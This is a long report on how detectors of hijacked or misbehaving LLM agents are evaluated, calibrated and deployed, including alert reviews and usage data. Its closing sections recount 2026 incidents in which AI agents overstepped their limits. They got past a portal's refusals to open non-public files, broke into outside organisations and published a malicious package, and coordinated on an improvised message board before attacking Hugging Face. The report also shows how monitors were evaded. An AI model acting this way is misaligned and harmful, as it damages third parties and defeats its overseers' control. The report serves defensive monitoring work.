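These weaknesses are common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces, including those of TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard. In test sets that mixed good and bad traces, between 16% and 86% of the traces were bad, far more than most operators would expect among their own sessions. None of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, six had no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one considered attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some studies.

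A test can mislead even when its traces come from several sources. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that turns each session into a graph of its steps and their dependencies. It learns from benign sessions only and sets its threshold at a high percentile of their scores, as an operator would. The paper reports high recall with a false positive rate under 1%. However, the benign training traces come from one collection, while the attacks and failures come from three other benchmarks. Collections differ in format, tools and length, so a detector can score well by recognising which collection a trace belongs to.

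Most of the traces in these studies come from benchmarks in which a language model plays the customer, writes the anomalies or generates the whole session. Such studies are useful for comparing methods and finding ways they fail, but the shop can't use the results to predict the false positive rate with its own customers.

### Moving a baseline to another model

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports the most direct test of what happens to a baseline when the model behind the agent changes. The detector learns only from healthy runs.

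At each step, the detector records three groups of numbers: a rough encoding of the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about the words it produced, and details of the action, such as its type and whether it caused an error. A small network predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. The detector then compares the prediction with what the agent did. Let z be the size of the error, measured in standard deviations above its usual level in healthy runs. The detector adds these errors up in a running sum, a method from quality control known as CUSUM:

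new sum = max(0, old sum + z − κ)

The allowance κ keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. An agent that slowly drifts off its task might produce errors of z = 1 at every step, each too small to stand out. The sum grows by 0.5 per step and passes the threshold at the ninth step. A single surprising step with z = 3 raises the sum from zero to 2.5, and if ordinary steps with z = 0 follow, the sum falls back to zero five steps later.

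The detector keeps a separate sum for each of the three groups and compares the largest with the threshold. Dubey sets the threshold using a separate set of healthy runs. For a false-alarm budget of 5%, the threshold is the level that the largest sum exceeds at some point in only 5% of those runs.

Dubey built a baseline from runs of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and applied it to runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and planned faults. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and 75% of healthy runs raised a false alarm. With a baseline built from Llama's own healthy runs, the AUROC was 0.885, so the poor result came from using the Qwen baseline and not from Llama runs being especially hard to judge.

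Moving the threshold alone would not have improved the AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. Recalibration meant rebuilding the baseline, including the predictor and the usual size of its errors. The running sum may have made things worse, because if a new model's style makes every prediction slightly less accurate, the small errors add up even when nothing is wrong.

Fitting the detector takes less than two seconds, but someone first has to collect healthy runs from the new model. Dubey treats 15 runs as the minimum. A threshold set at the highest score from 15 healthy runs has an average false positive rate of about 6%, so the shop would need far more runs.

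Applying a baseline from Qwen2.5 7B to the 3B version also produced results no better than chance. But a baseline from the 3B model's own runs reached only 0.556, so the 3B runs may simply have been hard to judge.

The results deserve some caution because Dubey worked alone, the paper is a preprint, and the experiments used mock tools, research tasks and mostly injected faults. The agents ran on small open models, except for those using Gemini 2.5 Flash. A larger model might write and act more consistently, or differ even more from its predecessor. Dubey has released the code and traces, so others can check the analysis.

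A different detector performed only slightly worse on a model missing from its training data. Liu and colleagues, who built OpenClawBench, trained the detector on labelled runs from five models and tested it on 455 runs from a sixth. F1 was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when the training data included the sixth model. The detector flagged 16% of the runs, the same share that was labelled anomalous. Its training data included anomalies as well as normal runs, and the sixth model used the same tools and benchmark as the other five. Dubey's baseline contained only healthy runs from one model. A baseline pooled from several models might work better for a new model, but neither experiment tested this.

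Changing the simulated customer can also affect a detector's accuracy. Naagarajan and Streif scored customer-service runs by how much the agent's text differed from the text of successful runs. The AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local open model did. A score based on the agent's internal activations, the numbers inside the model as it chooses its next action, stayed about the same at 0.781 and 0.810. Operators who use the model through a provider's service usually can't read those activations.

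### When the ranking carries over but the threshold doesn't

Dubey also applied the detector, without changing its design, to 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs from AFTraj-2K, another project's collection of agent runs. The AUROC was 0.745, so failed runs still tended to score higher than healthy ones. But with a false-alarm budget of 5%, recall was 4.8%, about the same as flagging 5% of the runs at random. An AUROC of 0.745 would correspond to a recall of about 24% at a 5% false positive rate if both kinds of run had normally distributed scores with equal spread. Dubey concludes that the detector's ranking carries over to other agents but its threshold doesn't.

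The length of the runs explains part of the shortfall. In 61% of the failed runs, the session ended within three steps of the fault, before a running sum could build up. Only 53 runs continued for nine steps or more, and the detector caught 51% of those. The shop's delivery queries take only a few tool calls, so a running sum would work poorly for them at any threshold.

On ATBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs, the AUROC was only a little higher, at 0.779, but recall was very different, at 31%. The detector caught about half the runs in which the agent used more access than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

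Dubey then looked at failures that nobody had injected. These runs used a temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) of 0.9, compared with 0.2 in normal service. Of 30 runs, 11 failed. The detector kept its old baseline and ranked the failures no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42. In seven of the 11, the agent had stopped before finishing, which leaves little for a running sum to add up. Eleven failures are too few for a firm estimate, but they raise doubts about how much we can learn about natural faults from injected ones.

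Matching the temperature did not solve the problem. In a follow-up with 55 runs at 0.9, Dubey built the baseline from the healthy runs, but 36% of healthy runs still raised a false alarm, perhaps partly because the sample was small. In a separate comparison, the false positive rate was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.9 (17% and 16%), but recall fell from 54% to 40%. At a higher temperature, a detector can evidently miss more failures without raising more false alarms.

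### Checks that need no baseline

That comparison also included two simpler checks that don't need a log of normal runs. In Dubey's tasks, the agent gathers figures with its tools and reports a total. One check recalculates the total from the tool results the agent received, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task requires.

| Method | Failures caught at 0.2 | Healthy runs flagged at 0.2 | Failures caught at 0.9 | Healthy runs flagged at 0.9 |
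|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline detector | 54% | 11 of 63 | 40% | 6 of 38 |
| Check of the total | 60% | 0 of 63 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Checks of the total and the required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 | 96% | 0 of 38 |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures from the runs at 0.2, so the checks have an advantage on those runs. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the two unchanged checks together caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. With 64 healthy runs, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 4.6%. The same checks caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 8B, but only ten healthy runs were available to test for false alarms.

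These checks work only when a program can recalculate the task's answer. The shop could confirm that each refund matches the price on the order and that the agent opened the order before paying. It couldn't write a similar check for whether a reply to an angry customer was reasonable. Recalculation also wouldn't reveal a wrong but plausible price in the order database, because the check would use the same price.

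Dubey also tested a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the reviewer. In a labelled sample, it caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy cases. It caught every case where the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted tool results, a fault the baseline detector caught every time. If such a reviewer had to confirm each alert before a person saw it, it would dismiss most of the correct alerts about corrupted tool results. Newer models may do better, but an operator adding a reviewer should measure its recall for each kind of fault.

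### Rare attacks and legitimate lookalikes

After their audit, Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on labelled attacks as well as legitimate sessions. These detectors are therefore not baselines of normal activity, and few operators have thousands of labelled attacks to train on. The detectors' exact error rates may not apply to baselines, but operators have to set and adjust thresholds for both in the same way.

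Most of the experiments use AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. In the attacks, a tool's output contains hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent. The researchers set each threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data.

One detector combines the number of calls to each tool with ten general features, such as the length of the trace and of the tool results. Its AUROC is 0.879, with a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. At an attack rate of 2%, these rates imply 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions and a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. A neural network that also uses the sequence of calls had a precision of 24%, but its recall was 68%, below the 80% that the threshold was meant to achieve.

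Precision also depends on which benign traces are included. AgentDrift contains "hard negatives", which are benign traces that resemble attacks. The detector with tool counts flagged 12% of the ordinary benign traces and 39% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was therefore 0.117 when all the benign traces were ordinary, 0.076 when 27% were hard negatives, and 0.039 when all were hard negatives.

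The shop's business customers may be hard negatives in this sense, since a support session about a large account can look a lot like someone copying records. If the baseline period contains few of them and the next quarter brings many, precision drops even if the detector, threshold and attack rate stay the same.

### Tools that the detector has never seen

Abbasi and colleagues tested how new tools affect a detector by hiding the names of a random share of AgentDrift's 103 tools at test time. The sessions stayed the same. The table compares results with no tool names hidden and with all of them hidden.

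| Detector | AUROC, all familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False positive rate, all familiar | False positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 28% | 28% |
| General features and tool counts | 0.88 | 0.79 | 19% | 66% |
| General features and sequence of calls | 0.94 | 0.67 | 4.5% | 74% |

The detector that performed best on familiar tools was the worst of those tested when the tools were unfamiliar. Its performance declined gradually as the share of calls to unfamiliar tools rose. By the time that share reached half, adding tool counts to the general features no longer helped.

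The sequence detector uses one code for every unknown tool, but the training traces contain no unknown tools, so the code's effect on the score was arbitrary. It happened to push scores towards "attack", which raised the false positive rate. When the researchers replaced a random fifth of the tool names with this code during training, the false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% regardless of how many tools were unfamiliar, although the AUROC still fell to 0.79. A baseline designed to treat every new tool as abnormal would also flag harmless uses of new tools.

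In another test, the researchers trained the detectors on four of the five domains and tested them on the remaining one, where all the tools were new. The false positive rate of the detector with tool counts rose to between 50% and 72%. A detector that reads each step's full text instead missed more attacks in two domains. Its recall was 80% on the standard test, but only 62% in email and 35% in banking. Its AUROC was still 0.95 and 0.92 in those domains, so it ranked the sessions well but its threshold was too high. The banking data contains a different mix of attacks, which may explain part of the drop there. Operators could easily miss such a drop in recall, whereas they would notice a surge in false alarms.

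A possible remedy is to reset the threshold using recent unlabelled sessions. The researchers took 200 such traces from each new domain and chose the threshold that flagged the same share of traces as in the standard test. This reduced the false positive rate of the detector with tool counts to 22% to 31%, still above its original 19%. The sequence detector's recall at a 2% attack rate was only 12% to 27%.

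Resetting the threshold restored the number of alerts but could not improve how the sequence detector ranked sessions. Its AUROC in the new domains was only 0.64 to 0.74, so many legitimate sessions scored higher than the attacks and triggered alerts instead. The full-text detector had kept its ranking accuracy, so a new threshold should help it more. Two hundred traces is also a small sample for setting a threshold, and if the traces are unlabelled, some may be attacks.

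In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a language model trained on labelled anomalies. They trained it on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, but left out embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical setting. The F1 score for detection was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when the training data included embodied tasks. However, leaving them out reduced the model's success at finding the faulty step from 53% to 38%.

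Reading text may have helped the detector, because a language model can infer something about an unfamiliar action from its description, while a detector that counts tool names can't. But the team created the anomalies the same way in every domain, by inserting an error into a good trace and having a language model continue from there, so the detector may have learned to recognise that procedure. Half the test traces were anomalous, so the F1 score gives little idea of precision when anomalies are rare.

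### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, another benchmark of hijacked agents. None ranked the sessions better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The detector with tool counts flagged 22% of the benign sessions and about the same share of the hijacked ones. When the researchers trained the same types of detector on other AgentDojo tasks, the AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.996, so these types of detector could learn to distinguish hijacked from benign sessions in AgentDojo.

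The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful attack, so the experiment can't identify which difference caused the drop in performance. A likely contributor is that the detectors had learned accidental features of the data. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" occurs in 74% of the benign traces but only 5% of the attacked ones. A detector based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. An operator who builds a baseline from test runs and applies it to customer traffic risks a similar failure if the test requests all follow a few templates.

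Some accidental features are also easy for an attacker to change. Attacked traces in AgentDrift contain unusually short tool results, and the detectors relied on this. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the tool result that carried the attack, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the detector with tool counts and from 68% to zero for the sequence detector. They did not test whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

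AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, was the only detector that worked on both benchmarks, and it hadn't been trained on either. It shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. With Llama 3.3 70B as the language model, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. Abbasi and colleagues registered their predictions for this test before running it, whereas most of their other analyses repeated work whose rough outcome they already knew. However, Meta had evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

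AlignmentCheck needs no baseline period, but most of its alerts were still false when attacks were rare. On AgentDojo it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of benign ones, which gives a precision of about 10% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, it flagged 3.8% of benign sessions and precision rose to 32%. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31% of legitimate sessions, and precision was 5%. The shop would therefore have to measure the false positive rate on its own sessions, even for a monitor that isn't trained on them.

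## What alert reviews, usage records and surveys show about deployed agents

Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data storage and analysis, ran a detector on its own staff's agent sessions and reviewed 610 flagged sessions. For each one, the reviewers looked at the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
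| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 unresolved sessions were bad. The reviewers went through 29 sessions for each one they confirmed, which would take about seven hours at 15 minutes per session.

### How Snowflake's detector works

The detector uses language models to judge each trace instead of learning a baseline, so its errors come from those judgements rather than from an unrepresentative log. According to Snowflake, OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents for behaviour inconsistent with what the user intended.

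The system first converts each trace into a standard sequence of events, removes sensitive data and splits long sessions into overlapping pieces. A triage stage selects suspicious items and sends them to a separate stage for a decision. The system then combines the results into one finding per session and links it to the original events, so a reviewer can check the evidence.

If a model returns a malformed answer or part of the input is missing, the system records a failure instead of classifying the session as benign. Otherwise, a monitor that crashed on 5% of sessions would count them all as harmless and miss about 5% of the harmful ones, however good its models were.

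Snowflake built this version to find people using agents for cyber misuse, not as a general detector of agents that exceed their instructions. Even so, some of the 21 confirmed cases involved agents exceeding their instructions. Some were attempts that other controls had already blocked.

### Why authorised work looked dangerous

Most of the flagged sessions involved defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, system log analysis or code optimisation. Such work often uses the same steps as an attack. For example, an agent may list the available roles and test which have access to find out why a job can't open a table, and an intruder might do the same to look for a way in.

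According to Snowflake, neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore probably not have removed most of the false alarms. Before anyone escalates an alert, the company plans to show who owns the session, what the owner was authorised to do, what they requested and what effect the agent had.

A learned baseline would probably flag many of the same sessions, because troubleshooting is less common than routine work and often touches more systems. The shop could reduce these alerts by checking whether a session that reads many records is linked to an open support ticket. It would still need to check that the ticket justifies reading those records, since a dishonest employee can open a ticket.

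The problem also appears in data from many companies. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Its model Claude rated the risk of each call, and in the highest-rated group, agents were building hidden ways to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations, but it can't tell from the calls alone.

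### What remains unknown after an alert review

The 610 reviews contain no information about bad sessions the detector missed. The reviewers would have seen the same alerts whether it missed none (100% recall) or 189 (21/210, or 10% recall).

The false positive rate is also unknown, because Snowflake doesn't say how many legitimate sessions the detector scanned. The 561 false alarms would be 2.8% of 20,000 legitimate sessions, but only 0.1% of 500,000.

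A detector can have low precision and still be good at telling bad sessions from legitimate ones if bad sessions are rare. If 1 session in 1,000 was bad, the counts imply that the detector was about 37 times as likely to flag a bad session as a legitimate one. If 1 in 100 was bad, it was less than four times as likely. Snowflake says the results don't represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions, the reviewers used a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained unresolved.

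The company also mentions 98.2% accuracy in connection with faster models. Accuracy is the share of all sessions that a detector classifies correctly, and it is a poor guide when bad sessions are rare. If 1% of sessions are bad, a detector that never raises an alert is 99% accurate.

In a separate account, Snowflake describes two internal trials of a two-stage detector for the same product. One covered about 6,000 sessions by staff who test the company's defences by attacking them. The first stage found potentially risky activity by every one of these users, but the detector raised no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. That result is correct only if they all stayed within the authorised scope, and Snowflake doesn't say whether anyone checked.

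The other trial covered about 12,000 traces from engineering staff. The detector flagged three people, and reviewers confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were doing development work that resembled mapping a network. The rate of one correct alert in three can't be compared directly with 21 in 610, because it counts people rather than sessions. Three alerts are also too few for a reliable estimate.

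To look for missed cases, this evaluation had three reasoning models independently review every trace, including those the detector had classified as benign. People then examined the traces on which the models disagreed, so they would not have seen a bad trace that all three models missed. Snowflake doesn't report how many missed cases this review found. The company now runs the detector on about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or about 36 at most.

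### How long agents work unattended

An operator using a learned baseline also needs to know how quickly normal work changes. The best figures with dates come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A session can contain many turns, so the figures below can't be used directly as thresholds for sessions.

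The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeded, rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

Suppose a team set an alert at 25 minutes in September to flag 0.1% of turns, and then left the threshold alone. How many turns it would flag in January depends on the shape of the distribution between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. Anthropic says nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable, so let 1% of turns last more than 10 minutes at both dates, and let the tail beyond that follow a power law:

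share of turns longer than t minutes in January = 0.1% × (45/t)ᵃ

For the share above 10 minutes to be 1%, a has to be 1.53. The share above 25 minutes is then

0.1% × (45/25)^1.53 = 0.25%

The 10 minutes is an assumption, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. The share would be 0.19% with 5 minutes and 0.34% with 15. The same calculation for both dates gives the following rates.

| Threshold | Turns flagged in September | Turns flagged in January |
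|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| 45 minutes | 0.02% | 0.10% |

With 10,000 legitimate turns a month, false alarms at the fixed 25-minute threshold would rise from 10 to 25. If two bad turns a month also exceeded the threshold, precision (the share of alerts that flag bad turns) would fall from 17% to 7%, even though the agent was no more dangerous.

A threshold can also be too high for the team that uses it. If a team still worked like the September users, the January threshold would flag only 0.02% of its turns and would miss an agent stuck in a loop for 40 minutes. Updating the threshold as habits change has a similar drawback, because a faulty 30-minute turn would have raised an alert in September but not in January.

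### How often to update the threshold

The increase from 25 to 45 minutes over about 14 weeks is roughly 4% a week. At that pace, a month-old threshold would produce about 30% to 55% more false alarms than intended. Setting a 0.1% threshold from a log of 10,000 turns introduces a random error of about the same size, because only ten turns are expected above the threshold. The monthly updates that AWS recommends for stable agents therefore look reasonable for this kind of drift. Weekly updates based on a quarter as many turns would probably increase random error by more than they reduced the error from drift.

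How the threshold is calculated also matters. A threshold based on the median and the median absolute deviation would have hardly moved between September and January, because the typical turn hardly changed. Recalculating it every month would therefore not have stopped the increase in false alarms. An operator who checked only the median for drift would also have missed the change.

Most of the usual triggers for recalibration would have missed this increase too. Anthropic found that it was smooth across model releases, and suggests that users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks while the product improved. A team that recalibrated only after model updates could have had thresholds several weeks out of date.

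The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic gives two possible explanations: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. If the second is right, a baseline from late December would have been unrepresentative of February even if the agent and tools had stayed the same.

Elapsed time is also an unreliable metric because it depends on the model's speed. Anthropic notes that a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as quickly. If text generation took up the whole turn, an agent that used to run out of control for 45 minutes would do the same things in 18 minutes and stay below the 25-minute threshold. Counting tokens or tool calls avoids this problem.

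### Changes in how people supervise agents

Users' habits also change with experience. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns for those with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users intervening when something needs correcting instead of approving each step.

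A baseline built in the first month after a company gives its staff a coding agent would therefore reflect the habits of beginners. If the company treated interruptions as a sign of trouble, that metric could nearly double as staff gained experience, even with no new fault in the agent.

Among Anthropic's own employees, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall doesn't contradict the figures for all users, which count interruptions per turn rather than interventions per session. An operator should therefore check which metric another company used before copying its estimate of drift.

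All of this comes from one company's products, and Claude Code users mostly write software. If a support agent handles short delivery queries, its longest sessions may not grow. Anthropic couldn't do the same analysis for its API customers because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. Customers would have to record those links themselves.

### New tools and new users

A later 2026 report by Anthropic gives less detail, but says the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. As more people start using agents, the mix of beginners and experts behind a company-wide baseline can change even if no individual changes their habits.

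The tools are changing too. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports figures from Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor. The share of its customers' environments containing infrastructure for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, rose from 16.7% in January 2026 to 22% by August. New customers could explain part of the increase, but if the customers were the same, about one in sixteen of those without the protocol in January had added it by August. As the previous section showed, unfamiliar tools can sharply raise a detector's false positive rate.

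Agents can make baselines of human behaviour out of date. Britton and Harrison (2026), in *When the Baseline Changes*, quote the head of security at their company, Abnormal AI. He used to treat commands from the accounting team in PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, as a reliable sign of a break-in. Accountants now use language models to write code, so the old alert produces false alarms. Adding the commands to the baseline would end those alarms, but it could also hide an intruder who runs PowerShell from an accountant's computer. This is one company's account, and Abnormal sells behavioural detection.

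### How operators rate their own baselines

Abnormal AI also commissioned or ran a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. In the press release announcing the results in November 2026, Abnormal says that 46% were "not at all effective at establishing what normal behavior looks like for AI agents". Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior while they’re still defining normal* describes the question as covering how well organisations could both establish and maintain baselines. These are different tasks, since a company could build a good baseline but have no process for updating it.

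About two in five respondents called their organisations very or extremely effective. Only about 14% gave a middling rating, which is odd because companies presumably have this skill to varying degrees. Many respondents may have been mainly reporting whether they had a baseline for agents at all. About half said they did, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

Other answers are hard to reconcile with these. About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as service accounts and agents, than from people. Yet for each type of non-human identity that Help Net Security lists, only about half kept baselines. IT Brew reports that 87% considered behavioural baselining "mostly or comprehensively operationalized" in their organisations. Perhaps respondents were thinking mainly of people's accounts when they answered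 the question about baselining, and of service accounts with fixed schedules when they compared non-human identities with people.

With 525 respondents, random sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether people can judge their own detection, since a baseline can seem effective when its threshold is too high to raise many alerts. The self-ratings measure teams' confidence, not their recall or false positive rates. Abnormal also benefits if companies conclude that they need help with baselines.

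The obstacles respondents named are more informative because teams meet them in their work. The most common were false positives and difficulty defining normal activity. One healthcare security leader described an authorised user who might log in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year. A three-month baseline would make this person look like a regular user, and an alert for returning after a long absence would flag legitimate work. An agent that prepares an annual report would cause the same problem.

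Just over half of respondents said their organisations usually needed at least four hours from detecting an anomaly to completing the investigation and any repairs. The question covered all behavioural anomalies, not just those involving agents, and the reported times may include periods when nobody was working on the problem. But an agent can do a great deal in four hours, so an alert that only starts an investigation may not prevent harm.

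### When the log doesn't identify the agent

Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal, told IT Brew that companies struggle to define normal behaviour because they lack a good inventory of their agents. She recommends listing every agent and giving each one an owner who decides what is normal for it. A software company's security chief told Abnormal's researchers that when an agent exists for only 30 seconds on a virtual machine, the security team may see its network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

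Surveys by other vendors suggest that poor records are common. In a Palo Alto Networks survey (Help Net Security, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, 2026), 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did, and 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities. ITPro reports that only 12.5% of respondents to the Salt survey could consistently trace every agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. Salt's standard is much stricter, which may explain most of the gap between the two results.

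When an agent uses an engineer's account, the engineer's baseline includes the agent's faster and broader activity, so an intruder who steals the engineer's password can do more without raising an alert.

Many respondents to the same surveys reported incidents. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes a survey, paid for by the security vendor Zenity, in which 53% of organisations said agents had exceeded their intended permissions. In Salt's survey, 49.8% of respondents had confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorised action by an agent within the past year.

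An operator can't use these percentages as base rates, because they count affected companies rather than bad sessions. A company whose agent runs 120,000 sessions a year counts as affected whether one session goes wrong or a thousand do, and a company whose detector missed every bad session may report none.

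## How long agents' unauthorised actions went undetected in three 2026 incidents

An operator can remove bad sessions from a log only after someone has found them, and three incidents in 2026 show how long finding them can take. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian health statistics portal, Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

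| Incident | Unauthorised actions | Developer found them | Days undetected by the developer | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 | 24 September |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three cases | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth case found later | January | August or later | At least 182 | September |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |

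All but the last of these gaps are longer than the two to four weeks of logs that AWS recommends for a baseline.

The incidents are not a random sample, because the table can't include undiscovered cases. The discoveries were also connected. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review that followed the same attack. Had that attack happened three months later, the April case might have gone unnoticed for six months. All three incidents also occurred while developers were testing their own models, so they are weak evidence of how long a shop would overlook misconduct by its support agent.

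### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and researchers use the portal for aggregate statistics. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public medical spending as part of an internal capability evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent gained access anyway, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

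OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, 30 days after discovering the breach, by writing to a public mailbox. Government systems had failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Little is public about the logs on either side. OpenAI must have kept some record of the session, since it found the breach almost eight weeks later. Albanese said the portal's blocks had clearly told the agent "no", so the agent's trace probably contained refusals followed by successful access. An operator could score that pattern as suspicious, though agents also meet refusals in ordinary work. A simple alert for visits to government websites would have been less useful. The government at first thought three other sites might be affected, but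 Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later described the agent's activity there as apparently normal.

### Anthropic's evaluations

In the exercises that led to the Anthropic incidents, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it had reached by publication had noticed anything.

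In one of these sessions, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic didn't learn from the removal which session the package came from.

The review covered 141,006 runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explains in a later alignment assessment that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the search overlooked some with internet access, including those from the January incident. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An operator who had deleted the six known runs in July and treated the remaining logs as clean would have kept the January run.

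Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. The search could still have missed an incident if the first scan did not recognise its signs.

Nobody had noticed earlier because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The paper doesn't give the sample size. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of runs, the sample would have had a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of including none of the seven runs in the four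 incidents.

The transcripts existed throughout, but it is less clear what network logs Anthropic and its evaluation partner kept. Anthropic wrote in July that both could have reviewed "evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly", which suggests some network logs existed. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He wrote in September that Anthropic's first reply had not answered these questions.

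Anthropic has since tested newer monitors on the incidents, and its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A set of offline monitors that read the model's written reasoning missed the case with the malicious package because they treated the model's claims that it was in a simulation as true. A count of connections to outside addresses would not have depended on what the model claimed. Since these exercises were supposed to run without the internet, a written rule allowing no such connections would have been enough. A baseline learned from runs with the same misconfiguration might have classed them as normal.

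### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the behaviour that led to this attack. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, and shared an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, an agent first left a message for others on that server on 12 May. The table shows what staff and monitoring tools detected afterwards.

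| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
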